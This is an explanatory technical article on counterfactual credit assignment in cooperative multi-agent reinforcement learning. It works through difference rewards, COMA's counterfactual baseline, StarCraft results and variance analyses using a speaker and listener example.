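# Counterfactual credit for messages in multi-agent reinforcement learning: COMA and its successors

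## Messages, shared rewards and the counterfactual question

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, the whole team receives one reward. For example, a group of warehouse robots might earn a point whenever any robot brings a box to the loading bay. The shared reward gives the robots a common goal, but it makes it hard to tell which robots helped, because one that did nothing useful receives the same points as the rest. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, action or message contributed to such a reward.

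One family of methods tackles this problem with counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the outcome that would have followed if one action or message had been different and the rest of the situation had been the same. If the team would have received the same reward without a certain message, that message deserves no credit. Counterfactual outcomes can't be observed, so these methods usually get their values from a second run of the simulator or a learned prediction.

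### A team that talks

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which Amato (2026) sets out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, every agent observes only part of the environment's state and chooses an action based on its own history of observations and actions. The actions together move the environment to a new state and produce one reward shared by all agents. Designers often train such agents in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use information from all of them, and then let each agent act using only its own observations.

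Messages can be added to this model with little change, as actions for the sender and observations for its teammates. Amato notes that if messages were instantaneous and noiseless and carried no penalty, the best policy would be for agents to share every observation at every step. That is usually intractable, so agents have to learn what to say, when, and to whom.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) defines a message as an action that other agents observe but that has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. A message can therefore help only by changing what its recipients do. If a sender says something useful to a listener who has not yet learned to interpret it, the message earns no reward, and learning then discourages the sender from sending it again. The paper addresses this by passing error derivatives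 back through the channel from recipient to sender during training. This requires a channel that derivatives can pass through, whereas a counterfactual method needs only a value for each alternative message.

Suppose a speaker can see that a prize lies behind the left of two doors. A listener, who cannot see it, will open one door at the next step. The speaker can say "left", say "right" or say nothing. The listener opens the door the speaker names, or tosses a coin to choose if the speaker says nothing. The left door is worth 10 to the team and the right door 2, so the expected returns are 10 for "left", 2 for "right" and 6 for silence. Early in training, the speaker says "left" with probability 0.5, says "right" with probability 0.3 and stays silent with probability 0.2.

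### Learning from a return

The return is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end of the task, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what the agent has observed. A Q-value is the expected return after a given action, or a given joint action of the whole team, in a given state, if all agents follow their current policies from then on. The figures 10, 2 and 6 are Q-values. The learners don't have access to these values, only to the returns of individual rollouts. A rollout is one run of the agents from a given point to the end of the task. Many methods therefore train a critic, a function that predicts return. A centralised critic takes in information from all the agents and is used only during training.

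A policy gradient is the direction in which to change a policy's parameters to raise expected return, estimated from samples. The simplest algorithm draws a message *m*, observes the return *R*, and moves the parameters along *R* ∇log π(*m*), which makes *m* more probable in proportion to *R*. All the returns in the example are positive, so every draw makes the drawn message more probable, even when it is "right". A single update can therefore make the policy worse, but the policy improves on average because "left" gets larger updates and the probabilities must sum to one. A gradient estimate that changes a lot from one set of samples to the next has high variance, which slows learning.

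The usual cure is to subtract a baseline *b* from the return. With *b* = 6, a draw of "left" counts for +4 and a draw of "right" for −4, and each pushes the policy the right way at once. The return or Q-value minus the baseline is the advantage. The subtraction adds no bias (no error that would remain however many samples one drew) as long as *b* does not depend on the message under judgement. The reason takes one line:

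Σₘ π(*m*) ∇log π(*m*) · *b* = *b* · ∇ Σₘ π(*m*) = *b* · ∇1 = 0

The message probabilities always sum to one, so giving every message the same weight adds nothing to the expected policy gradient. If *b* varied with the message, it could not be factored out of the sum. In the extreme case, *b* would equal each message's value: 10 for "left", 2 for "right" and 6 for silence. Every advantage would then be zero, and the speaker would learn nothing.

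### The difference reward

The counterfactual comparison itself is older than the neural-network methods that now use it. In 2001 Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, considered how to pay each member of a large collective of learning programs so that the collective as a whole does well. Their proposal now goes by the name of the difference reward:

*D*ₐ = *r*(*s*, *u*) − *r*(*s*, (*u*₋ₐ, *c*ₐ))

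Here *s* is the state, *u* is the joint action, *u*₋ₐ is the joint action without agent *a*'s action, and *c*ₐ is a default action that replaces it. The first term is the team reward, and the second is the reward the team would have received if *a* had taken the default action. When the default amounts to taking no part, the difference is leave-one-out credit, which is the value with an agent's contribution minus the value without it. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film.

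The second term does not contain *a*'s actual action, so any change in that action changes *D*ₐ and the team reward by the same amount. Giving every agent the plain team reward also has this property, but the subtraction makes the signal less noisy. Suppose a second pair of agents randomly adds 20 to the team's reward or takes 20 away. A speaker may then receive −10 for saying "left" and 22 for saying "right". If the comparison holds the other pair's behaviour fixed, the 20s cancel. They cancel exactly here because the two pairs' contributions are added together. Where agents interact, some of the noise remains.

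For messages, though, the formula as written is useless because *D* is always zero. The reward at the step when the speaker sends a message doesn't depend on what it says, since the door opens one step later. Replacing "left" with silence while keeping the rest of that step's joint action therefore leaves *r* unchanged.

Summing difference rewards over the following steps does not help either. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) does this, subtracting at each step the average reward over the agent's own policy. At the step when the listener opens the door, the comparison varies only the speaker's action at that step, which no longer matters. The total is therefore zero whether the speaker said "left" or "right". The paper is not about communication, and it offers a proof that the subtraction adds no bias. But the proof takes the later terms out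 of a sum over the present action, as if that action had no influence on later states, which is the only influence a message has.

Similar delayed effects occur in network routing, where one router's choice changes the load on routers further along. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, handle them with an "effect set", which contains every agent, at every later time, whose state would change if the first agent's state changed. Their comparison clamps all of these states to a fixed value together. The subtracted term is then again independent of the first agent's choice, so the credit stays aligned with the team's reward. They stress that the clamped history is fictional. It need not obey the system's dynamics, and the method does not try to work out what would really have happened. The calculation therefore takes little computation, but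 it also credits the speaker with the listener's work. If an unopened door is worth 0, clamping both agents gives "left" a credit of 10, "right" 2 and silence 6, the same as their returns.

The more natural comparison lets the listener respond to the changed message. That means subtracting expected returns instead of immediate rewards. With silence as the default:

| Message | Expected return | Expected return after silence | Leave-one-out credit |
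|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| "right" | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 |

### What the comparison costs

The direct way to find out that silence is worth 6 is to return the simulator to the same state and run it again with silence in place of "left". Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that each agent's difference reward needs a separate simulation. One rerun per agent may not be enough, because the listener tosses a coin after silence. A single rerun therefore returns 10 or 2, and the credit for "left" comes out as 0 or 8. The credit settles at 4 only when averaged over many reruns. A learned model can replace the simulator, but any errors it makes will affect the credit.

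The other drawback is that somebody has to choose the default. Any fixed default keeps the agent's interests in line with the team's, but the choice changes the credits. If the default were "right" instead of silence, the credits would be +8, 0 and +4. The ranking would be the same, but silence would look helpful and "right" would look harmless. Readers therefore need to know the default to interpret the sign of a credit.

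The default also affects how fast agents learn. Wolpert and Tumer tested this on the bar problem, in which each player chooses which nights of the week to go out, and the team's reward for a night drops if too few or too many players turn up. They tried three defaults: staying at home, going out every night, and a fictional "average" move that spreads the player's visits evenly over the week. When players chose a single night, teams with the average default quickly reached the optimum, while teams with the stay-at-home default did well but fell short of it. The every-night default did badly when players chose few nights but caught up when they chose six of the seven, which made it nearly the same as the average default. A default close to ordinary behaviour seems to leave the least noise, even if no player could actually make that move.

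Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, still lists repeated simulation and hand-picked defaults as obstacles. Huang replaces the simulator with a centralised critic and draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions, so that it changes as the agent's behaviour does. In simulated highway driving with two to seven controlled vehicles, Huang reports that this method did better than several established ones, and that a single sampled default worked better than an average of several. Part of the reasoning is that a critic's predictions are reliable only for actions that were common in its training. The same concern applies to silence, because a critic trained on a speaker that is rarely silent has little data for predicting what silence would have been worth.

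### Four operations that are easy to confuse

Substituting a default replaces the agent's choice. In this case the speaker says nothing instead of "left", what happens afterwards follows from that silence, and the value to subtract is 6.

Averaging over the agent's own policy uses no default. It weights the value of each message by the probability that the speaker would send it, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. The credits become +3.2 for "left", −4.8 for "right" and −0.8 for silence. Wolpert and Tumer called this the Aristocrat Utility, but they used fixed defaults in their own experiments because an agent whose reward depends on its average behaviour will change that behaviour, and the average with it. COMA, the method of the 2017 paper, builds its baseline by the same averaging. Credit against the policy average can differ sharply from credit against a fixed default. Once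 the speaker has learned to say "left" every time, the policy average is 10 and "left" earns a credit of zero, although its credit against silence is still +4. The policy average can therefore show which message to prefer, but not whether the speaker helps the team.

Deleting a message removes it from the channel after the speaker has sent it. In the example this gives the same 6 as substituting silence, but the two results can differ. In the networks that Foerster and colleagues trained in 2016, each agent's own last message is one of its inputs at the next step, so a speaker whose message was deleted would still receive that message as input, whereas a speaker that chose silence would receive silence. A deletion can also be limited to one recipient. The deleted message has to be replaced with something, whether silence, an empty text or a placeholder. If the listener has never received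 this null message before, the return may drop more because the input is unfamiliar than because information is missing.

C3, a method for teams of language models, uses a leave-one-out sample baseline. The algorithm draws several messages in the same situation, runs each to the end, and compares each return with the average of the others. Suppose three draws give "left", "right" and "right", with returns of 10, 2 and 2. Then "left" gets a credit of 10 − 2 = +8 and each "right" gets 2 − 6 = −4. If all three draws had been "left", each would have got zero. The baseline adds no bias, because the other draws are independent of the one being judged, but with so few draws it varies widely from batch to batch. Over many batches it averages 6.8, the same as the policy average. Leaving out a sample does not remove the speaker from the team, so the baseline estimates the speaker's usual return rather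 than what would happen if the speaker fell silent.

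## COMA: a baseline that averages over one agent's actions

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) compares the Q-value of the action an agent took with the average Q-value of all the actions it could have taken at that moment. Foerster and colleagues released the method in 2017 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2018. It keeps the idea of the difference reward but replaces the extra simulations with a learned critic and the default action with the agent's own policy. Amato calls it very influential, though few people use it now because newer methods tend to do better.

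### Separate actors, one critic

Each agent in COMA has an actor, a network that turns the agent's own history of observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. The agents share one set of actor weights but can still behave differently, because each receives its own observations and an identifying number. Training also uses a single centralised critic, which takes as input the true state of the environment, or the histories of all the agents if the simulator doesn't provide that state.

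A centralised critic alone doesn't solve credit assignment. The simplest way to use one is to train it to predict *V*(*s*), the expected return from state *s*, and multiply every agent's update by the temporal-difference error *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*). Here *r* is the reward at this step, γ is the discount factor and *s*′ is the next state. The error is positive when the step went better than the critic predicted. But it is the same for every agent, so an update can reinforce an agent's bad action because a teammate did something good at the same step. Foerster and colleagues point out that this noise gets worse in large teams, where many agents explore at once.

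### The counterfactual advantage

COMA instead computes a separate advantage for each agent *a*:

*A*ₐ(*s*, *u*) = *Q*(*s*, *u*) − Σᵤ′ πₐ(*u*′ | τₐ) *Q*(*s*, (*u*₋ₐ, *u*′))

The first term is the Q-value of the joint action *u* that the team took. The sum is the baseline, which holds the teammates' actions *u*₋ₐ fixed and averages the Q-value over every action *u*′ available to agent *a*, weighted by the probability that *a* would have chosen *u*′ given its history τₐ.

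For the speaker who knows where the prize is, the baseline is the policy average of 6.8, and the advantages are the familiar +3.2 for "left", −4.8 for "right" and −0.8 for silence. Weighted by the speaker's probabilities, they average to zero:

0.5 × 3.2 − 0.3 × 4.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 − 1.44 − 0.16 = 0

This happens under any policy, since the calculation subtracts a weighted average from the very values that went into it.

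Holding the teammates' actions fixed removes the noise those actions add to the advantage. Suppose again that a second pair of agents adds 20 to the team's return or subtracts 20 with equal probability, this time through an action at the same step as the speaker's message. When the pair adds 20, "left" has a Q-value of 30 and the baseline is 26.8. When the pair subtracts 20, the Q-value is −10 and the baseline is −13.2. The advantage is +3.2 both times. A baseline of *V*(*s*) would average over the other pair's actions too and stay at 6.8, so the advantage of "left" would be +23.2 when the pair adds 20 and −16.8 when it subtracts 20.

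COMA's baseline is the expected value of letting the speaker choose its message again, so the speaker is still in the team in both terms of the formula. Leave-one-out credit against silence was +4 for "left", −4 for "right" and 0 for silence. Under the speaker's current policy those credits average 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 from each gives COMA's advantages. The subtraction removes nothing that learning needs, because the 0.8 is the same whichever message the speaker sends. But 0.8 is also how much the team currently gains from having a speaker that talks, so COMA's advantages leave out a number that somebody would want when deciding whether the channel is worth keeping.

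### A critic with one output per action

The baseline needs a Q-value for every action the agent might have taken. If *n* agents each have |*U*| actions, there are |*U*|ⁿ joint actions, and a conventional Q-network has one output for each. With five agents and ten actions each, the network would need 100,000 outputs.

COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as part of its input and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated, so ten in this case. The input grows only linearly with the number of agents. A single pass through the network gives both terms of the formula. The Q-value of the chosen action is one of the outputs, and the baseline is the average of all the outputs, weighted by the actor's probabilities. For the speaker, an accurate critic would output 10, 2 and 6. The network can process all the agents in one batch.

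The counterfactual values take little computation to produce, but they must also be accurate. The critic is trained with TD(λ), whose target mixes observed rewards with the critic's own predictions of later ones. At λ = 1 the target is the observed return. Each step provides a target only for the joint action the agents took, so the outputs for the agent's other actions, which the comparison depends on, are not corrected at that step. Their accuracy depends on how well the network generalises from other occasions when the agent took those actions. To ensure that agents kept trying every action, Foerster and colleagues gave each one a minimum probability of ε/|*U*|, with ε falling from 0.5 to 0.02 over 750 training episodes. Poor estimates for rare actions also have a fairly small effect on the baseline, because it gives those actions little weight.

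### The aristocrat utility

COMA's advantage has the same form as Wolpert and Tumer's "Aristocrat Utility", loosely named for its comparison of an agent's actual action with its average one. Wolpert and Tumer derived it by looking for the payoff with the least noise. They measured noise by opacity, which compares how much a payoff changes with other agents' moves to how much it changes with the agent's own. They considered all payoffs that subtract from the team's utility a term independent of the agent's own move. Under approximations they describe as usually benign, expected opacity is lowest when that term is the team's expected utility given everyone else's moves.

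They fell back on fixed defaults because of a self-consistency problem. Suppose the speaker learns by storing an estimated payoff for each message, and has correctly learned +3.2, −4.8 and −0.8. It then starts saying "left" 90 per cent of the time, with 5 per cent each for "right" and silence. Its average is now 9.4, so the payoffs are +0.6, −7.4 and −3.4. All three stored estimates are wrong because the speaker's own learning changed its average, even though the doors and the listener stayed the same.

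A policy gradient avoids this because it never stores the payoff. Each update uses the advantage once, as a fixed weight on ∇log π, and the next update computes a new advantage from the new policy. The baseline changes with the policy, but its expected contribution to the gradient is zero at every update.

It matters that the weight is fixed, because the expected advantage is zero under every policy. If the baseline were differentiated too, the gradient of an agent's expected advantage would be zero everywhere.

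### Why the baseline adds no bias

The proof extends the one-line argument for a single speaker to a team. Write *b*(*s*, *u*₋ₐ) for the baseline. Its part of the expected gradient is

−E[ Σₐ ∇log πₐ(*u*ₐ | τₐ) · *b*(*s*, *u*₋ₐ) ]

When the state, the histories and the teammates' actions are fixed, an agent's baseline is a constant, so its contribution to the gradient averages to zero over that agent's own action, as it did for the speaker. This holds for every state and every set of teammates' actions, so the contribution is still zero after averaging over them and summing over the agents.

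The argument depends on *b* not containing the agent's own action and on agents choosing independently, each from its own history. Because of this independence, fixing the teammates' actions does not change πₐ. If the team instead drew its actions from a joint distribution, the teammates' actions would be evidence about the agent's own, and πₐ would no longer give the correct weights for averaging over that action.

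The proof shows only that subtracting the baseline adds no bias. The first term of the advantage also comes from the critic, and errors there do bias the gradient. Suppose the critic values silence at 9 instead of 6. The baseline rises to 7.4 and the advantages become +2.6, −5.4 and +1.6. Their average under the policy is still zero, but each silence now makes the speaker more likely to be silent again, even though silence is actually worse than its average message.

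### What the convergence lemma assumes

With the baseline gone, the expected gradient is E[Σₐ ∇log πₐ · *Q*(*s*, *u*)]. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of the agents' probabilities is the probability of the joint action. The team's gradient therefore has the form of the gradient for a single agent that picks joint actions. Foerster and colleagues use this to borrow a convergence result for single-agent methods from Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*. The main conditions are:

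- The policy is a differentiable function of its parameters. Konda and Tsitsiklis ask for two derivatives, with bounds on them.
- Actor and critic both learn slowly enough, and the actor much more slowly than the critic, so that the policy is almost stationary from the critic's side.
- The critic's form is compatible with the policy. In the original theorem the critic is linear, and its features must span the components of ∇log π.
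- The critic learns by TD(1). For values of λ below but close to 1, Konda and Tsitsiklis show only that the gradient becomes small.

Under these and some further assumptions, the limit inferior of the gradient's norm is zero with probability one. This means the policy repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to a point where no small change to its parameters would improve it. In practice, that point is usually a local optimum, which may be far from the best policy.

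The version of COMA that Foerster and colleagues tested does not meet these conditions. Its critic was a deep nonlinear network, λ was 0.8, and the actor and critic had the same learning rate, although the critic took more steps. Such departures are normal in deep reinforcement learning, but they mean that the lemma does little to explain the experimental results.

A more serious objection is that the reduction to a single agent treats the joint policy as a function of the state, when each actor's policy depends on its history. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this step is valid only if the agents can observe everything. Under partial observability, a critic that takes in the state but not the histories can bias the gradient by an unbounded amount, because its value for a state is an average over all the histories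 that might have led there.

Amato illustrates the bias with a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. At each step, an agent can listen for a noisy clue or open a door. Listening changes what the agents know but not where the tiger is, so a state-based critic assigns no value to it. The agents therefore learn to guess at a door without listening first.

The same error can affect messages. Suppose the simulator's state records where the prize is but not what the listener has heard. The state after "left" is then identical to the state after silence, so a one-step target that uses only the next state's value will be the same for both messages. Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that takes in both histories and state, which removes the bias but adds some variance. COMA's general formulation allows a critic based on joint histories, but the critic in the experiments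 used the state and the current observation of the agent being evaluated.

### The StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. They chose StarCraft partly because, unlike many simpler test environments, it can't be returned to an arbitrary state and replayed, which rules out computing difference rewards by rerunning the game. Each of the four maps had identical teams on both sides: three marines (3m), five marines (5m), five wraiths (5w), or two dragoons with three zealots (2d_3z). The game's built-in AI, which follows reasonable but imperfect hand-written rules, controlled the enemy. The agents could move, attack, stop or do nothing, and had no channel for messages.

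Earlier work on these battles usually gave one controller a view of the whole map. Here each agent could see only as far as a ranged unit can fire. This restriction also removed a built-in command that walks a unit into range before it attacks, and it left agents unable to tell a dead enemy from one out of sight. On 5m, the win rate of a simple script that runs forward and concentrates fire on one enemy at a time fell from 98 per cent with the full view to 66 per cent with the restricted one.

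At each step, all the agents received the same reward, which was the damage they had inflicted minus half the damage they had taken, plus 10 points for each kill. A win brought another 200 points plus the team's remaining health.

The comparison methods each changed some part of COMA:

- IAC-V and IAC-Q (independent actor-critic) have no centralised critic. Each agent's critic uses only that agent's information and predicts either *V* or the Q-values of its own actions.
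- Central-V has a centralised critic that predicts *V*(*s*), and updates every agent with the shared temporal-difference error.
- Central-QV learns both *Q*(*s*, *u*) and *V*(*s*) centrally and uses *Q* − *V* as the advantage.

The experimenters ran 35 independent trials of each method. After every 100 training episodes, they froze learning and ran 200 evaluation episodes. The table gives the mean percentage of wins over the final 1,000 evaluation episodes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

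| Map | IAC-V | IAC-Q | Central-V | Central-QV | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 47 ± 3 | 56 ± 6 | 83 ± 3 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 |
| 5m | 63 ± 2 | 58 ± 3 | 67 ± 5 | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 |
| 5w | 18 ± 5 | 57 ± 5 | 65 ± 3 | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 |
| 2d_3z | 27 ± 9 | 19 ± 21 | 36 ± 6 | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 |

The cleanest test of the counterfactual baseline is to compare COMA with central-QV, since both have a central Q-critic and differ in what they subtract. COMA won more often on all four maps, but the two confidence intervals overlap on every map except 5w. If we treat the trials as independent, COMA's lead is about 4 ± 6 points on 3m, 10 ± 10 on 5m, 6 ± 3 on 5w and 8 ± 7 on 2d_3z, with an average of 7 ± 3.5 points. The baseline very probably helped by a moderate amount, though we couldn't be sure from 3m alone that it helped at all. These results don't fully support the stronger conclusion by Foerster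 and colleagues that COMA "strictly dominates" central-QV and that the baseline is crucial.

Even in this comparison, the methods differ in two ways. Central-QV subtracts one learned function's prediction from another's, and the two can have different errors. COMA takes both terms from the same critic, so any error that is equal across an agent's actions cancels. Part of the 7 points may come from this cancellation rather than from holding the teammates' actions fixed.

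Centralising the critic seems to have mattered more than the choice of baseline. Central-QV beat IAC-Q by 13 to 27 points, although the independent critics also shared their early layers with the actor, so the gap may not come from centralisation alone. Foerster and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate value estimates. They also found COMA's training more stable than central-V's, which they attribute to its gradient shrinking as the policy settles on one action, as with the speaker who always says "left" and gets an advantage of zero.

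Foerster and colleagues compared the best COMA agents from each map, rather than the average, with the best published controllers, which had the full view and the convenient attack command. On 5m, the COMA agents won 95 per cent of games, while two centralised controllers won 99 and 100. On 5w, they won 98 per cent, while controllers trained on a larger map won 70 and 74. The mixed team of dragoons and zealots remained difficult. The best COMA agents won 65 per cent there, and the best centralised controller won 90. The simple script, which had the same restricted view as COMA, won 63 per cent, well above COMA's mean of 47.

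## Variance and bias in COMA's gradient

COMA's baseline probably added a few percentage points to the win rate in the StarCraft tests. How much more a better baseline could add depends on how much of the remaining error in the gradient is variance. The rest is bias, which comes mainly from the critic and can't be removed by any baseline.

### Where the errors come from

An agent's update at a given step depends on the state, its teammates' actions and its own action, all of which vary at random. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen et al., 2021) splits the update's variance into a part from each source and shows that a baseline affects only the part from the agent's own action, with the state and the teammates' actions held fixed.

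COMA can still remove the noise that teammates' actions add to the return. When the second pair of agents adds 20 to the return, a baseline that stays at 6.8 gives all three messages large positive weights, so the update depends heavily on which message the speaker draws. COMA's baseline avoids this by rising with the messages' values.

Random events after the step also add variance. If the speaker stays silent, the listener's coin toss makes the return 10 or 2. An update that uses the observed return varies with the toss, while a critic with accurate Q-values averages over it. Using a critic therefore lowers the variance but introduces any errors the critic makes into the update.

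Those errors can substantially bias the gradient. Suppose the speaker's policy is a softmax, which turns one adjustable number per message, called a logit, into a probability. On average, COMA changes each logit in proportion to the message's probability times its advantage. With accurate values, the changes are +1.6 for "left", −1.44 for "right" and −0.16 for silence. With the critic that overvalues silence at 9, they become +1.3, −1.62 and +0.32, and any other valid baseline would give the same three averages. When the gradient is averaged over a dozen or more sampled messages, the squared bias from this one error is larger than the variance.

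Bootstrapping, or training a critic partly on its own predictions of later returns, can spread errors in those predictions from late steps to earlier ones. The predictions also lag behind the agents' changing policies. Training on complete returns avoids spreading errors this way but gives the critic noisier targets. A critic that takes only the state as input has a further bias, which remains even with unlimited data.

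### The baseline with the least variance

Kuba and colleagues assume an exact critic and ask which baseline gives the least variance. Fix the state and the teammates' actions, and write *Q* for the Q-value of the agent's action and ∇log π for the score, the direction that makes that action more probable. The variance of the update with baseline *b* is

Var(*b*) = E[(*Q* − *b*)² ‖∇log π‖²] − ‖E[*Q* ∇log π]‖²

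The expectations run over the agent's own actions, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The last term does not contain *b*, and the other is a quadratic in *b* with its minimum at

*b*\* = E[*Q* ‖∇log π‖²] / E[‖∇log π‖²]

Any other baseline has an excess variance of

Var(*b*) − Var(*b*\*) = (*b* − *b*\*)² · E[‖∇log π‖²]

Both *b*\* and COMA's baseline are weighted averages of the Q-values. COMA weights each action by its probability, while *b*\* weights it by its probability times the squared length of its score. Actions that would move the parameters a long way therefore count for more in *b*\*.

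The policy network may have some 10,000 parameters, which makes these lengths expensive to compute. Kuba and colleagues therefore measure the score with respect to the logits instead. For a softmax, its squared length is 1 − 2π(*m*) + Σₖ π(*k*)², which is largest for rare actions. For the speaker:

| Message | Q-value | Probability (COMA's weight) | Squared length of score | Weight in *b*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
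| "left" | 10 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.306 |
| "right" | 2 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.377 |
| nothing | 6 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.316 |

This gives *b*\* ≈ 5.72, while COMA's baseline is 6.8. The expected squared length is 0.62, so COMA's excess variance is (6.8 − 5.72)² × 0.62 ≈ 0.73. The next table compares four baselines for this policy and for a later one that sends "left" 90 per cent of the time, "right" 5 per cent and silence 5 per cent.

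| Baseline | Excess variance, early | Total variance, early | Excess variance, later | Total variance, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 22.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| COMA's policy average | 0.73 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Value of silence | 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Optimal | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

For the early policy, COMA removes almost all the variance that a baseline can remove. Using the value of silence as the baseline removes even more, but only because that value, 6, happens to be close to the optimal baseline of 5.72. If the listener opened no door after silence, silence would be worth 0, and using it as the baseline would leave an excess variance of 9.0, compared with 2.0 for COMA.

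The totals in the table hold only if the critic has averaged out the listener's coin toss. Using observed returns instead would add about 3.1 to every total for the early policy, which is more than the whole variance under COMA. If the second pair of agents added or subtracted 20, the excess would be about 249 with a baseline fixed at 6.8 and still 0.73 with COMA's baseline.

Under the later policy, COMA's baseline has risen to 9.4, well above the optimal baseline of 4.4. The speaker now says "left" nearly every time, so each "left" barely changes the logits, while the rare draws of "right" and silence change them a lot. The optimal baseline is much closer to the values of these rare messages, but COMA's higher baseline gives them advantages of −7.4 and −3.4. The variance of COMA's gradient falls to zero once the speaker always says "left", but in this example it rises first.

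Having no baseline beats COMA for the later policy only because the returns happen to be close to zero. If every return were 100 higher, the variance with no baseline would be about 2,000, and COMA's would not change. The bounds that Kuba and colleagues derive reflect this difference:

Excess with no baseline ≤ *D*² (Var[*A*] + *b*²) ≤ *D*² (ε² + (β/(1 − γ))²)

Excess with COMA ≤ *D*² Var[*A*] ≤ *D*² ε²

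Here *D* is the maximum length of the score, *A* is COMA's advantage, and Var[*A*] is the variance of that advantage over the agent's own actions. COMA's baseline is *b*, the largest absolute advantage in any situation is ε, the largest absolute reward is β, and the discount factor is γ. The largest possible return is therefore β/(1 − γ). COMA's bound is lower because it has no term for the overall level of the returns.

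The bounds are loose, though. For the early policy, the tighter bounds are about 57 with no baseline and 12 with COMA, while the actual values are 20.3 and 0.73. The bounds also don't determine which estimator is noisier in a particular case, as the later policy shows.

### Tests of the optimal baseline

Kuba and colleagues give a numerical example with the same pattern as the later policy. An agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, while the optimal baseline is close to 44. Switching to the optimal baseline cuts the variance from 1,015 to 673. The agent seldom tries the best action, so it gets a very noisy signal about the action it most needs to learn.

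Adding the optimal baseline to COMA made training steadier and produced policies that earned higher rewards on three easy maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard set of battles between a learning team and scripted enemies. The comparison used five runs per method.

They also tested the baseline with a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. On one of the harder SMAC maps, the win rate rose from zero to 90 per cent. To keep the comparison fair, both versions used a Q-critic and omitted PPO's usual advantage estimator, which relies on state values. The version that won no games was therefore not standard multi-agent PPO, and the increase may overstate what the baseline would add to a well-tuned system.

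Kuba and colleagues measured noise as the standard deviation of the gradient's length during training. It fell by two thirds on a map with three agents against five enemies, but by only 3 to 9 per cent on four simulated robots in which separate agents controlled the body parts. Performance still improved on most of the robots, with the largest gain on the six-agent one.

### Centralised and decentralised critics

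In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) compare a centralised critic, which takes in every agent's history and action, with decentralised critics, which each take in only one agent's. They prove that the expected gradients are the same once both have learned the correct values. This is because the decentralised critic's value for an action is the centralised critic's value averaged over what the teammates might have seen and done, and the expected gradient already includes that average.

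The gradient's variance is at least as large with a centralised critic as with a decentralised one. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If both agents choose at random, a decentralised critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5, whereas a centralised critic assigns it 3 or 0, depending on whether the other agent picks milk or vodka.

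COMA's baseline removes some of this variation. Cereal has an advantage of 3 − 1.5 = +1.5 when the teammate picks milk and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 when the teammate picks vodka. Subtracting the policy average from the decentralised critic's value gives +0.5 in both cases. COMA's advantage is therefore correct on average, but it pushes the agent away from cereal whenever the teammate picks vodka. This remaining noise disappears when teammates' contributions add up, as with the pair worth plus or minus 20.

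The noise can also come from what teammates have observed. In the 2024 extension of this work, Lyu and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each try to guess a coin flip that only the other can see. The team gets 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. A decentralised critic always predicts 0, which is the best it can do from one agent's information. A centralised critic's predictions have a variance of 50, and this variation doesn't help either agent guess.

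Kuba and colleagues put upper limits on the extra variance, comparing each centralised estimator with a decentralised one that has no baseline:

Centralised critic, no baseline: at most (*n* − 1)(ε*B*)² / (1 − γ²)

COMA: at most (εₐ*B*)² / (1 − γ²)

Here *n* is the number of agents, εₐ is the largest absolute advantage for the agent in question, *B* is the greatest length of that agent's score with respect to its network's parameters, and ε is the largest absolute advantage for any agent. COMA's limit does not contain *n*, but it can still be large if one agent can undo its teammates' mistakes with a single action, because εₐ is then large. The derivation also treats successive steps as independent draws, although steps in the same rollout are not independent.

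Because the expected gradients are equal, centralised critics and COMA's baseline also can't help agents escape a poor local optimum. Lyu and colleagues show this with the Climb Game, where two agents receive a reward of 11 if both choose their first action but as little as −30 if only one does. When both start by choosing at random, the first action has a low expected reward for each of them. With either a centralised or a decentralised critic, they settle on a safer pair of actions with a reward of 5. The centralised critic learns that the best pair gives 11, but each agent's update averages over what its teammate currently does. A speaker and a listener have the same problem if a new signal increases their reward only once both use it.

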